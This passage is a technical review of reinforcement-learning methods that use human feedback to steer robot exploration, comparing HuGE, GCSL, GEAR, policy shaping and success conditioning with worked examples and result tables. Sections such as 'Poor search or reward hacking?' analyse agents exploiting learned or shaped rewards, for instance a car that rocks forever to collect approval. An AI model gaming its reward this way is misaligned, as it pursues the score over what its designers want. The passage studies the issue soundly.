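For steps 6 and 7, HuGE uses goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), the procedure of Ghosh and colleagues that pairs each action with every later state. A 100-step attempt in the simulated kitchen gives up to 5,050 such examples. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

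$$\sum \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, s_{t+h},\, h),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the robot took in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+h}$ is the state it reached $h$ steps later. The sum contains no reward and no human score. In practice the policy does well even without being told the number of steps left, and both the working version of GCSL and HuGE leave it out.

The procedure then repeats with data from the improved policy. Learning was much slower when Ghosh and colleagues gathered all the data with one fixed policy.

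Ghosh and colleagues prove that a robot can become competent by copying its own clumsy attempts if two conditions hold. The environment must be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The policy that gathered the data must also give every action some chance in every state. The policy that best fits the relabelled data then also has the highest probability of success, meaning that the robot is at its goal when the attempt ends.

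A real network fits the data imperfectly. If its action probabilities differ from the best fit by at most $\epsilon$ in every situation, its success rate over an attempt of $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon T$ below the best possible. In a 100-step task, an error of 0.001 lowers the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. With an error of 0.01, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Success, as defined, also does not depend on speed, so a roundabout route counts as much as a short one, although the policies in the experiments took fairly direct routes.

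Hindsight experience replay (HER), an earlier method by Andrychowicz and colleagues, learns differently from the same kind of data. It saves each step of an attempt once with the original goal and again with one or more goals the robot reached. The reward for each version is 0 if the step meets the goal and −1 if it does not. Pulling a closed door ajar therefore earns −1 when the goal is a fully open door and 0 when the goal is a door standing ajar. An ordinary learning algorithm then estimates the return of each action for each goal.

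Substituting the goal afterward is legitimate because the original goal affected which actions the robot chose, but not how the door responded to them. The algorithm has to be off-policy because a robot pursuing the substitute goal from the start might have acted differently.

Estimating returns lets HER combine useful parts of different attempts, but it also makes training harder. The version that Ghosh and colleagues compared with GCSL needed a policy network, a value network and a slowly updated copy of each, while GCSL needs only a policy network. That version's results also varied more with the training settings than GCSL's did.

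Unlike HER, however, GCSL discards the fact that the attempt missed its original goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) restores this information by using the mismatch between the original goal and the achieved outcome as negative feedback. This feedback comes from the goal and the outcome, so it adds no human score either.

### Why relabelling needs a guide

Relabelling only produces examples for places the robot has been. To reach new places, GCSL relies on some randomness in the policy's actions and on generalisation, the network's ability to guess how to reach a new target from its experience with other targets. Torne and colleagues use a simulated floor of nine rooms to show how such guesses can fail. The robot had practised reaching rooms near the bottom of the floor. When it received a target near the top, it steered straight for it and ran into a wall. Further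 attempts produced more data about the wall, and exploration collapsed.

At first, Andrychowicz and colleagues similarly could not train a robot arm from scratch to lift a box to a target in the air. They recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box and started half the training attempts from there. They later found that the arm could learn without this help if the target was sometimes on the table, where the robot could reach it without grasping the box.

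Relabelling does not always fail in this way. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) reports experiments with contrastive reinforcement learning, a related method that also learns without rewards. The agent received one image of a block in the left-hand bin and no intermediate goals. It learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and then to pick it up, all before it had ever placed the block correctly. The paper does not clearly explain why the method explores so well, so it is hard to predict where it will work.

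The usual remedy for too little exploration is to seek novelty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a well-known example, Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of visited states, returns to one that it has rarely visited and acts at random from there. HuGE has the same structure but favours states that people judged to be close to the goal, rather than unfamiliar ones. In the nine-room test, the novelty-seeking robot found the target room only after exploring both sides of the floor, although the target lay along one path.

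Returning to a visited state before exploring can save many attempts, and how many depends on the choice of state. Suppose exactly one sequence of ten actions leads to the goal, with nine options at each step. A robot that acts at random needs about 3.5 billion attempts on average ($9^{10}$). If it can reliably return to the halfway state, each half takes about 59,000 attempts ($9^5$). But the robot does not know which visited state is the halfway one. If it has visited 1,000 states and returns to all of them equally often, the second half takes about 59 million attempts. Feedback that raises the halfway state's share of visits to 10% reduces this to about 590,000.

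*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a large pretrained model in place of human judgement to choose the archived state that looks most promising. The model also chooses the exploratory actions and which new states to keep, so it has a wider role than HuGE's annotators.

### When the chosen state becomes the goal

A person's choice of state can set an agent's training goal as well as direct its exploration. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) let a person pick a visited state and then trained the robot to reach it. Torne and colleagues regard this as perhaps the closest earlier work to their own, but the two methods use human input differently.

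Dynamical distance learning measures how far apart two states are by how long the robot takes to get from one to the other. If the robot touches the handle at step 10 and has the door ajar at step 25, the distance in that attempt is 15. A network learns to predict these numbers from many attempts. Every so often a person looks at the final states of several recent attempts and picks the one closest to what they want. That state becomes the goal $g$, and the policy learns to minimise

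$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, d(s_t, g),$$

the total predicted distance to the goal along the way. The negative distance is therefore the reward.

In HuGE, the designers fix the goal beforehand and people judge distances, whereas in dynamical distance learning, people choose the goal and the robot learns distances from its own experience. If someone picks an image of a hidden door because they think the door is open, hiding the door becomes the robot's objective until the next choice. If there is no next choice, the robot will still be pursuing that objective when training ends. This design is therefore objective-setting by the definitions used so far, even though a good choice also helps the robot explore.

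The method needs very few human choices. A robotic hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve 180 degrees in eight hours, using low-resolution camera images. The operator made ten choices, all in the first four hours, and the hand did about as well as one trained on a carefully designed reward. On most simulated walking tasks, Hartikainen and colleagues' method did better with 100 choices than Christiano and colleagues' preference method did with 750 comparisons. The comparison is not quite even, because each choice was among five states and the two methods used different learning algorithms.

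A learned distance can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one route takes two steps but reaches the goal only one time in ten, and another takes three steps and always succeeds. The program measures distances only between states that the robot visited in the same attempt, so it ignores the failed trips and the risky route looks shorter. Hartikainen and colleagues reduce this problem by minimising the total distance to the goal over an attempt, which counts the time the robot spends far from the goal after a failure. A robot that instead moved to the state that looked nearest to the goal failed to learn the valve task.

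Torne and colleagues object that dynamical distance learning explores only around the exact state a person picked. Their goal selector can score new states without querying a person again, and in their tests it needed about half as much human input.

Exploration bonuses can also combine features of the two designs. *SENIOR* (2025) gives an agent extra reward for visiting states that are unfamiliar and that people prefer. The purpose is exploration, as in HuGE, but the agent learns to maximise a reward that includes people's preferences.

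### Exploring without resetting the robot

HuGE starts every attempt from the same position. This takes no effort in a simulator, but in a real kitchen, someone has to close the cabinet each time, or a mechanism has to be built to do it. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne et al., 2023) removed this requirement with a system called GEAR. The robot alternates between two goals, so after opening the cabinet it tries to close it.

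Without resets, the robot may be unable to reach a state that looks promising from its current one. HuGE's goal selector does not account for this, and in reset-free tests it often chose targets the robot could not reach, leaving the robot trapped. GEAR adds a second model that estimates how often the training data contains each pair of starting state and target. If a pair is too rare, GEAR removes the target before applying people's comparisons. In the earlier three-state example, if the ajar door is out of reach, the gripper on the handle gets 62% of the visits and the resting arm gets 38%. If no target is within reach, the robot acts at random.

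The filter limits what people can steer the robot towards. GEAR can rule a state out entirely, based on the robot's experience rather than anyone's opinion, whereas in HuGE a wrong estimate can only make a useful state rare. Balsells and colleagues warn that counting past pairs is a reasonable test of reachability only in a small set of slow-moving systems.

Balsells and colleagues tried GEAR on a wheeled robot that had to cross a living room, with 453 comparisons from 40 online workers over eight hours, and on an arm that pushed a bowl, with 200 comparisons from 22 workers in one hour. Both robots improved, but both began with about ten demonstrations. The limitations they list include this use of demonstrations, the lack of any safety guarantee while a robot explores, and getting only one bit of information from each comparison.

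### The claim of unbiased learning

Torne and colleagues' central claim is that even when human feedback is wrong or missing, what the robot learns still converges to the best policy, though the robot explores less effectively. In other words, bad feedback slows the robot's search for the data it needs but does not bias what it learns from the data it finds.

The part about bias covers every state that the robot has visited. The relabelled examples stay true whatever the annotators thought, though annotators' mistakes can change how many examples each state has and how soon they arrive. If the robot has not yet reached the designers' goal, it can still get there eventually through exploration, because every visited state keeps some chance of being selected and the robot moves at random from whichever one it returns to.

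The delay may be very long. In the ten-action example, if bad feedback cut the halfway state's share to 1 in 10,000, the second half of the search would take about 590 million attempts, so eventual convergence would be of little use on a real robot.

An agent that maximises a score learned from the same answers "would take the reward function too seriously", as Torne puts it in MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*. If the hidden door has the highest score, that agent learns to hide the door. A HuGE policy may also become good at hiding the door, but it hides the door only when someone gives it the hidden door as a target. If the target is an open door, it should try to open the door.

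Torne and colleagues support this claim with experiments but do not prove it for the whole loop. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues supports the policy-learning step in deterministic environments where the data includes every action in every situation.

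## How well does steering withstand mistaken feedback?

Torne and colleagues argue that mistaken feedback slows HuGE's exploration without corrupting what the robot learns. Testing this requires giving the same flawed feedback to two agents, one that treats it as reward and one that uses it only to decide what to try. Researchers ran such comparisons more than a decade before HuGE, with agents that already had a correct reward and received human approval as extra help.

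### Approval as a reward or as a hint

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compared four ways of using a trainer's feedback to help an agent. The trainer watched the agent and pressed one button for approval and another for disapproval. A model learned to predict this feedback, $\hat H(s,a)$, and each method used the prediction differently, weighted by $\beta$.

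| Method | Rule | Where approval enters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | $R' = R + \beta \hat H$ | The reward |
| Q augmentation | $Q' = Q + \beta \hat H$ throughout | The choice of action and the update of the value estimates |
| Action biasing | $Q' = Q + \beta \hat H$ when choosing an action | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability $\min(\beta, 1)$, take the action with the highest $\hat H$; otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action |

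The experiments used two classic test problems, mountain car and cart pole. In mountain car, a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one, and it loses a point for every step until it gets there. In cart pole, a cart moves to keep a pole upright and gains a point for every step the pole stays up. Both rewards are correct by construction, so the model of human approval is the only flawed signal.

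Knox and Stone counted a method as fully successful if it beat both the same learner without human help and an agent that only followed $\hat H$, in total reward and in reward at the end of training. Action biasing and control sharing succeeded on both mountain car and cart pole. Q augmentation succeeded fully only on cart pole, where it earned significantly less than those two. Reward shaping helped on mountain car, but on cart pole even its best setting did not significantly change the results.

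The ranking held up across different values of $\beta$. The comparison covered each method's worst result, the range of weights that helped, and whether any single weight suited both problems. Action biasing and control sharing were the least sensitive to tuning, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

Adding approval to a reward can teach an agent the wrong behavior, as an invented example shows. Suppose the trainer likes to see the car rocking, and the model predicts an approval of 1.5 for each rocking step. With $\beta = 1$, each rocking step earns $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ points, so the car earns more by rocking forever than by reaching the top. Under action biasing, the same approval makes the car rock more often, but the reward for every step is still $-1$, and the value estimates reflect that penalty.

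The experiments tested reward shaping less severely than this example does, because the weight on approval faded. In their earlier study, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) reduced this weight by 2% after each attempt. At that rate, the rocking bonus would stop outweighing the penalty after 21 attempts. After 500 attempts, the weight would be 0.004% of its original value, so the agent would be optimising almost exactly the correct reward. The results therefore show which method speeds up learning, but not what happens to an agent that maximises human approval indefinitely.

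The earlier study also shows that agents can overcome flaws in a trainer's feedback. It used models of two trainers from a group of 19, one near the middle of the group and one the best. With either model, several of the combined methods eventually outperformed an agent that followed the model alone.

However, it also contains an exception to the later ranking. When the agent's value estimates started at zero, reward shaping was the only one of eight methods that consistently improved final performance. In mountain car, the agent loses a point at every step, so estimates that start at zero can only fall. Advice makes the agent try the approved actions first, so their estimates fall first and the disapproved actions start to look better. The agent then has to try those too before learning that they are worse. Starting from estimates of about −120 avoided this problem, and action biasing then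 earned the most total reward with both trainers' models. How well steering works can therefore depend on details of the learner that are unrelated to the quality of the feedback.

### Feedback that is rare or often wrong

Mistaken feedback is hard to study with human trainers because researchers can't control how often the trainers are wrong. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues replaced the trainer with a program that had access to the best action in every state, which let them set how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right. The agents played small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger.

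Their own method, Advise, treats each comment as evidence about which action is best and not as a quantity of reward. Let $C$ be the estimated chance that a comment is right, and $\Delta_a$ the number of "right" comments on action $a$ minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that $a$ is the best action is proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j}.$$

Suppose there are four possible actions. One has two more "right" comments than "wrong" ones, and the other three have no comments. If comments are right 80% of the time, the first action has an 84% chance of being the best. If they are right only 55% of the time, its chance is 33%, compared with 25% if there were no comments. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the agent's own experience, so unreliable comments have little effect.

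The table gives results for Pac-Man. Each figure is the gain or loss in total reward over 300 games, compared with the same learner without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible total.

| Method | Frequent, correct feedback | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | +0.77 | −0.01 |
| Action biasing | +0.58 | −0.33 |
| Reward shaping | +0.54 | −0.47 |
| Control sharing | +0.34 | −2.87 |

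The paper is inconsistent about the worst condition. The text attributes the results to feedback that was right only 55% of the time, while the settings printed above them describe feedback that was always right but followed only 10% of actions. The near-zero result for Advise fits the first description better, because Advise gives almost no weight to feedback with an assumed accuracy of 55%.

Limiting feedback to the choice of actions did not stop it from doing harm. Action biasing did about as badly as reward shaping, given the spread between runs, and control sharing did far worse than both. Griffith and colleagues had tuned their settings for perfect feedback. With those settings, a single comment could give the feedback control over the agent's actions, and that control faded by only 0.001 per step.

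Total reward includes everything the agent loses while it follows bad advice, so these figures measure delay rather than the quality of the final policy. They fit the claim that bad steering slows learning and show that the delay can be severe. With reward shaping, imperfect feedback in Frogger could also trap the agent in endless loops unless the reward for approval was small. These loops resemble the rocking car, but Griffith and colleagues mention loops as a risk of action biasing too, so a loop alone does not prove that the agent was exploiting its reward.

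Advise has its own weakness, because its formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If trainers share a misreading and give a wrong action ten more "right" comments than "wrong" ones, then at $C = 0.8$ Advise calculates a probability of more than 99.99% that the action is best. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) continues work on policy shaping and also uses human guidance to bias an agent's exploration.

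### HuGE on six simulated tasks

HuGE had no hand-written reward, so Torne and colleagues tested it against agents that maximised one and agents that maximised a score learned from comparisons. They used six tasks. Four Rooms and Maze are navigation problems on a flat map. In Pusher, a robot arm pushes a puck around walls. In Kitchen, an arm opens a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in turn. In Stacking, it stacks three blocks in a set order, and in Bandu it builds a small castle from four pieces.

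The table shows how far from the goal each agent ended, as an average and standard deviation over four runs. The units differ between tasks. GCSL is HuGE's learning procedure without human feedback. The agents in the last two columns both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One maximises a reward learned from comparisons, and the other a hand-written "dense" reward that gives credit for progress.

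| Task | HuGE | GCSL | Learned reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 1.15 ± 0.67 | 0.48 ± 0.39 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| Maze | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 29.6 ± 2.2 | 18.5 ± 5.6 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Pusher | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.00 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 ± 0.21 | 11.72 ± 0.11 | 3.43 ± 4.37 | 2.84 ± 2.72 |
| Stacking | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.1 ± 2.3 | 6.5 ± 0.1 | 6.6 ± 0.0 |
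| Bandu | 0.36 ± 0.73 | 12.87 ± 0.01 | 12.54 ± 0.01 | 12.75 ± 0.01 |

HuGE did best on five of the six tasks. The dense reward did best in Maze, where distance to the goal is a simple and accurate guide, and it nearly matched HuGE in Four Rooms. HuGE's advantage was largest in Stacking and Bandu, where the robot must complete several steps in the right order. With only four runs per method, some averages are uncertain. In Kitchen, for example, the standard deviation for the learned reward is larger than the average.

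The gap between HuGE and GCSL is not all due to human feedback, because HuGE also returns to a visited state and explores from there, which GCSL does not do. Torne and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of human feedback in another comparison, which they ran only in Four Rooms. An agent that returned to rarely visited states without human input ended 0.13 from the goal on average, compared with 0.02 for HuGE.

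### Noise, missing answers and a frozen goal selector

In these comparisons, a program answered in place of people. It calculated each state's distance to the goal and chose the closer state, so its answers contained no mistakes unless the researchers added them. They added mistakes in Four Rooms, where the agent starts about 1.6 units from the goal and the centres of neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 units apart.

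Adding random noise to the calculated distances made training longer, but the agent still learned to reach the goal. At a noise level of 1, the goal selector's scores had three peaks, only one at the goal. HuGE sent the agent to all three, and the policy learned to reach each one. Torne and colleagues argue that an agent maximising those scores could have settled on a wrong peak.

The program still gives the right answer more often than the wrong one at a noise level of 1, which sounds extreme on a map of this size. If the noise level is the standard deviation of a separate error for each state, the program picks the wrong one of two states about 36% of the time when they are 0.5 units apart and 13% of the time when they are 1.6 units apart. More labels therefore bring the goal selector closer to the truth. For two states 0.5 units apart, the majority of 25 answers would be right more than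 90% of the time.

Majority voting amplifies a mistake that most annotators share. If 70% of annotators mistake a hidden door for an open one, the majority of 25 answers is right less than 2% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that rate further. We can learn little from random noise about shared mistakes, or about annotators who mislead the robot on purpose.

Two further tests in Four Rooms reduced the amount of feedback. In one, the program answered only when one state was clearly closer to the goal than the other. With a threshold of 0.5 units, its answers showed little more than which room was closer, and the agent learned more slowly. In the other, Torne and colleagues stopped training the goal selector when the agent first entered one of the earlier rooms. The agent still reached the last room, but took longer the earlier this training stopped.

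Four Rooms is an easy setting for testing tolerance to noise. As noise increases, the goal selector's choices become closer to uniform, and on this map the agent that explored without human feedback already came close to the goal. Stacking and Kitchen would be harder tests because they allow far more useless exploration. HuGE's tolerance of noise in a small maze does not show that it could learn those tasks from equally poor answers.

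### Answers from people

In the crowdsourced Kitchen experiment, 109 human annotators gave 2,678 labels. On average, each gave about 25 labels and spent around two minutes on the task. HuGE learned faster from these labels than from the program's answers, which suggests that people noticed signs of progress that the program's simple distance formula missed. The crowd's labels also produced better results than 1,670 labels from only four people, so a wider mix of annotators did no visible harm.

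The annotators were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators. Before they began, they watched a video of a successful attempt and saw worked examples, which probably reduced their mistakes. The experiment shows that HuGE can learn from non-experts, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes HuGE can tolerate, because the researchers didn't vary the annotators' accuracy.

Torne and colleagues also trained a real robot arm, with one annotator per task. For a pick-and-place task with socks, the annotator gave about 130 labels over 20 hours of training according to the main text, or 30 hours according to the appendix. For the drawing task, the annotator gave 150 labels over six hours. In each case, the robot began with five imperfect demonstrations and improved during training. They did not train a robot on a learned reward for comparison, so these runs show that the method is practical,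 but not that it is more robust than the alternative.

In Four Rooms, five comparisons at a time worked about as well as 20 or 100, but one was too few. Torne and colleagues also tested a version in which people picked the target states directly, as in dynamical distance learning. Three of four runs of that version failed when people gave input only once every 500 attempts.

### Poor search or reward hacking?

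These results are good evidence that HuGE finds solutions that other agents miss. They are weaker evidence that it reduces reward hacking, because an agent that hacks its reward scores well on that reward. For each simulated task, a single hand-written formula supplied the dense reward, the program's answers and the distances in the table, so the agent with the dense reward trained on almost the same quantity that the researchers used to judge it. In Stacking, that agent ended 6.6 from the goal, hardly better than the 6.7 of an agent rewarded only for complete success. It failed to raise its own reward, so this was a failure of exploration or optimisation rather than reward hacking.

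The learned reward is a separate network, so an agent could hack it, but Torne and colleagues reported no run in which the learned reward rose while true performance fell. They blame wrong peaks in the noisy scores. An agent that settles on such a peak is hacking only if the peak scores higher than the goal.

The two agents in this comparison also differ in several other ways, any of which could account for part of the gap. HuGE learns by imitating relabelled attempts, while the agent with the learned reward uses PPO, which needs fresh data from its current policy. HuGE's goal selector takes the goal as an input, but the learned reward does not. HuGE's policy network has four hidden layers of 300 to 600 units, while the other agent's has two, with 256 and 64 units. HuGE's network also transforms its inputs in a way that makes abrupt changes easier to fit.

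To test this directly, researchers would use the same learner and network in both designs and introduce the same systematic mistake in the feedback, such as the hidden cabinet door. They would then plot the learned score against the door's true angle. If the score kept rising in the objective-setting design while the door stayed shut, that would be reward hacking. If the robot in the data-steering design still opened the door, but later than with good feedback, that would support the claim that steering is safer.

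### Later experiments with steered exploration

On four simulated tasks without resets, Balsells and colleagues found that GEAR, HuGE's successor, beat both HuGE and an agent with a learned reward. GEAR also succeeded whether the feedback came from a program, paid online workers or experts. More accurate feedback would not have stopped HuGE from choosing unreachable targets.

In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a human trainer instead suggests how to change an action, for example "more to the left", and a model learns to predict these corrections. In every second training attempt, the model adjusts the agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The task reward stays fixed, and the guidance ends after a set number of attempts.

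In a simulated billiards game, where the agent earned a point for each ball it pocketed, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the training needed by about a third. When simple approval scores guided exploration instead, the same gain took five times as many labels. In a second task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without colliding with anything. Learning without guidance was ineffective, but 350 to 500 corrections were enough, about a tenth as many as the approval scores needed. Demonstrations did better still, with only 50 to 100 labels.

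These figures are averages over five runs. The corrections came from a trained agent in billiards and a path planner in navigation, and Schiavi and colleagues used human feedback only for a final test on a real robot. Their main experiments therefore show how much good steering can help when the reward is sparse, but they do not show how much mistaken corrections would reduce performance.

Other recent systems still put human feedback into the reward. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes one, GUIDE, which adds a trainer's running scores to the task reward. When the trainer leaves, a reward model fitted to those scores replaces them, so the trainer's mistaken habits can keep influencing the agent.

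### Exploring without people

If an agent can explore well without human guidance, mistaken guidance is no longer a problem. *A Single Goal is All You Need* gives the best reason to think agents can sometimes do this. Its agent pursues the final goal in every attempt. The researchers tested it on three robot-arm tasks and one spiral maze, with five runs each.

An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at any of the robot tasks. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,300 at moving a block between bins and 15,900 at inserting a peg. A standard algorithm with a dense reward rarely reached the goal.

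The same study compared this single-goal agent with one that practised on a range of goals chosen by people, from easy to hard. The single-goal agent had considerably higher success rates on all four tasks. The intermediate goals contained no mistakes, so human guidance can hold an agent back even when it is accurate. But the second agent drew its goals at random from a fixed set. HuGE, which the experiments did not include, has a goal selector that adapts to where the robot has been.

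The single-goal method depends heavily on its learning algorithm. It turns each state into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compares states by measuring how similar their lists are. With a network that did not compare separate representations, the agent explored much less effectively. In a maze with an unreachable goal, the agent headed towards the goal, got stuck and left many areas unexplored. Removing the annotators from HuGE leaves an imitation procedure that does not produce similar results, as the GCSL column shows.

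A newer method also does without a goal. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards an agent for visiting states that reveal little about what will happen later in the same attempt. The aim is to find unfamiliar but meaningful situations, since an agent that seeks only surprise can get stuck watching random noise, such as television static. Without a goal, however, the method cannot favour a cabinet door over anything else in the kitchen that is new to the robot.

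*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the single-goal agent explores by maximising a hidden reward, the similarity between the states it visits and the goal. At the start of training, almost every state looks similar to the goal. When the agent passes through an area without finding the goal, training makes that area look less similar, so the agent moves on to places it has not tried. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route start to look more similar to the goal, and the agent returns to them. Training therefore corrects the agent's early mistakes about where the goal might be, without anyone labelling data.

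That correction works only while training can change the representations. In one experiment, where no person scored the agent's behaviour, Bastankhah and colleagues held the representation of a small patch of a four-room maze fixed so that it matched the goal's. The agent visited the patch far more often than it otherwise would have, and often detoured there even when it went on to reach the real goal.

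## Does the steering still shape the final policy?

Torne and colleagues call the policies that HuGE learns unbiased because people's answers affect only which data the robot gathers. People's mistakes can still affect the final policy, depending on the rule used to learn from that data. Some rules produce the same policy regardless of who gathered the data, but HuGE learns by imitating relabelled attempts, and this method often does not.

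### Where the claim holds

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest return a robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The average covers what the environment does after the action, and the maximum covers what the robot could do next. The behaviour policy appears nowhere. Each time action $a$ turns up in the data for state $s$, Q-learning moves its estimate a little towards the right-hand side. Steering changes how often these updates happen but not the value they approach.

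The standard convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the program keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, that every state-action pair keeps recurring in the data, and that the updates shrink at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, the estimates converge to $Q^*$, however wrong the people who steered the data collection were. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that designers can treat reaching a goal within a time limit as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so algorithms with such guarantees are available for it.

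Suppose the cabinet robot has two ways of gripping the handle. Grip A opens the door half the time and grip B always does, but the annotators prefer how A looks, so they steer the robot to use A in 900 of 1,000 attempts. The robot estimates A's success rate at 0.5, give or take 0.02, and B's at 1. If it then picks the grip with the higher estimate, it picks B every time. It would do the same if they had steered it to use B in 900 attempts and A in 100.

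None of the assumptions fully holds for real robots. Joint angles vary continuously, so a robot almost never encounters the same state twice, and a neural network has to replace the separate estimates. The network fits common situations best, so steering affects where its estimates are accurate. It has to extrapolate for actions missing from the data, and the maximum in the formula tends to select estimates that are too high, which is the winner's curse again. Combining a network, off-policy data and estimates built on other estimates can even make learning diverge.

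The theorem also requires the state to include everything relevant. Suppose a trainer can see a latch that the robot's camera can't, and suggests pulling only when the latch is open. Pulling then nearly always works in the data, so the robot will overrate pulling.

A value learner that gathers its own data can lose coverage without any human input. In one experiment in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, the researchers first trained agents for ten updates to move right in every situation, then gave them goals to reach all over a flat map. A Q-learning agent with hindsight relabelling never unlearned this habit, although its reward correctly measured the distance to the goal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent gathered too little data about anything other than moving right.

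### What imitation keeps

HuGE does not estimate values. It imitates recorded actions, and Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out what this kind of learning converges to. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto b(a \mid s)\; Q^b(s,a,g).$$

$b(a \mid s)$ is how often the behaviour policy took action $a$ in state $s$, whatever goal it was aiming for. $Q^b(s,a,g)$ is the chance of later reaching goal $g$ if the behaviour policy carries on as before, with later arrivals counting for less. The formula is Bayes' rule, so an action's share of the attempts that reached the goal depends on how often the robot tried it and how often it worked.

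The data gatherer's habits therefore remain in the policy as a factor. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not remove them, because the policy already copies the pattern in the data perfectly.

For the two grips, the products are $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ for A and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for B. After one round of imitation, the robot still uses A about 82% of the time ($0.45/0.55$), where the value learner would never use it. How much of the habit survives depends on how often A works:

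| Chance that A opens the door | Share of A after one round |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 100% | 90% |

Mediocre habits last longer than useless ones, which disappear at once. If both grips always work, imitation fully preserves the steerers' preference between them, so the steerers have chosen how the robot opens the door without ever scoring anything.

This fits Ghosh and colleagues' theorem that relabelled imitation can find the best policy in a deterministic environment. If the policy is also given the number of steps left, every action it can imitate led to the goal in that many steps and would do so again, so habits affect only the choice among routes that work.

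HuGE leaves out the number of steps left, which weakens this protection. Suppose a robot with its gripper on the handle waits 90% of the time and pulls 10% of the time. In a long attempt, most of the waits come before a successful pull, so relabelling records them as steps towards an open door. The robot then learns to keep waiting nearly 90% of the time, though it still opens the door eventually. HuGE's code removes the most obvious cases by dropping redundant states before it saves an attempt.

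### Does repetition wear the habit away?

If each new batch of data comes from the updated policy, the odds of A against B halve every round, from 9 to 1 at the start to 4.5 to 1 and then 2.25 to 1.

| Rounds of imitation | Share of A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% |
| 3 | 53% | 74% |
| 5 | 22% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 99.6% |

Ongoing steering stops this progress. If the annotators keep A at 90% of every new batch and the robot learns only from the latest batch, each round ends at 82% again. Old data also slows progress. HuGE stores all its attempts, and if the robot learned from the first two batches together, A's share after the second round would be 75% instead of 69%.

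If the robot never tried B, its factor is zero, and no number of rounds will bring it back.

When there is one fixed goal, this procedure is generally called *success conditioning*. It consists of keeping the attempts that succeeded, training the policy to imitate them, and repeating. Developers of language models use it when they fine-tune a model on its own best answers. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proved that a round of exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate, and that when it fails, it does so by hardly changing the policy.

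Russo's proof includes an identity for the size of the improvement. In a one-step problem, the relative gain in the success rate equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, both weighted by how often the behaviour policy takes each action. For the two grips this is $0.0225/0.3025$, or 7.4%, which is the rise from 55% to 59.1%. The same number measures how much the policy has changed. Developers can therefore estimate the improvement by comparing the old and new policies, without running new trials.

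Progress almost stops when actions have similar success rates. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the behaviour policy picks equally often. One round raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the possible gain. It would take 110 rounds for the policy to pick the better option 90% of the time.

Success conditioning also raises the probability of rare actions slowly. Russo shows that it is equivalent to improving the policy under a limit on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of change that penalises large increases in rare actions. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action once in 10,000 tries. With a chi-squared limit of 1, the new policy can take it at most about 1% of the time, whereas the same limit on the KL divergence would allow about 16%. So if bad steering has made the best action rare, one round of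 imitation can do little to restore it.

Russo left open whether repeated rounds converge to the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, then proved that they do, but only to the best policy limited to actions the initial policy sometimes took. Their proof assumes exact values in each round and some chance of success from every state.

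Their bounds on the speed are much weaker for longer tasks than for one-step tasks. For the two grips, the one-step bound guarantees a success rate within one percentage point of the best after ten rounds, when nine are actually enough. For longer tasks, the number of rounds grows at most as $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining shortfall. With a discount of 0.9, and at least one action worth 0.5 or more in every state at the start, $p$ is about 98 by their formula. Real tasks may need far fewer rounds than this worst-case bound allows, but the bound gives designers no useful assurance that bad steering will wear off in time.

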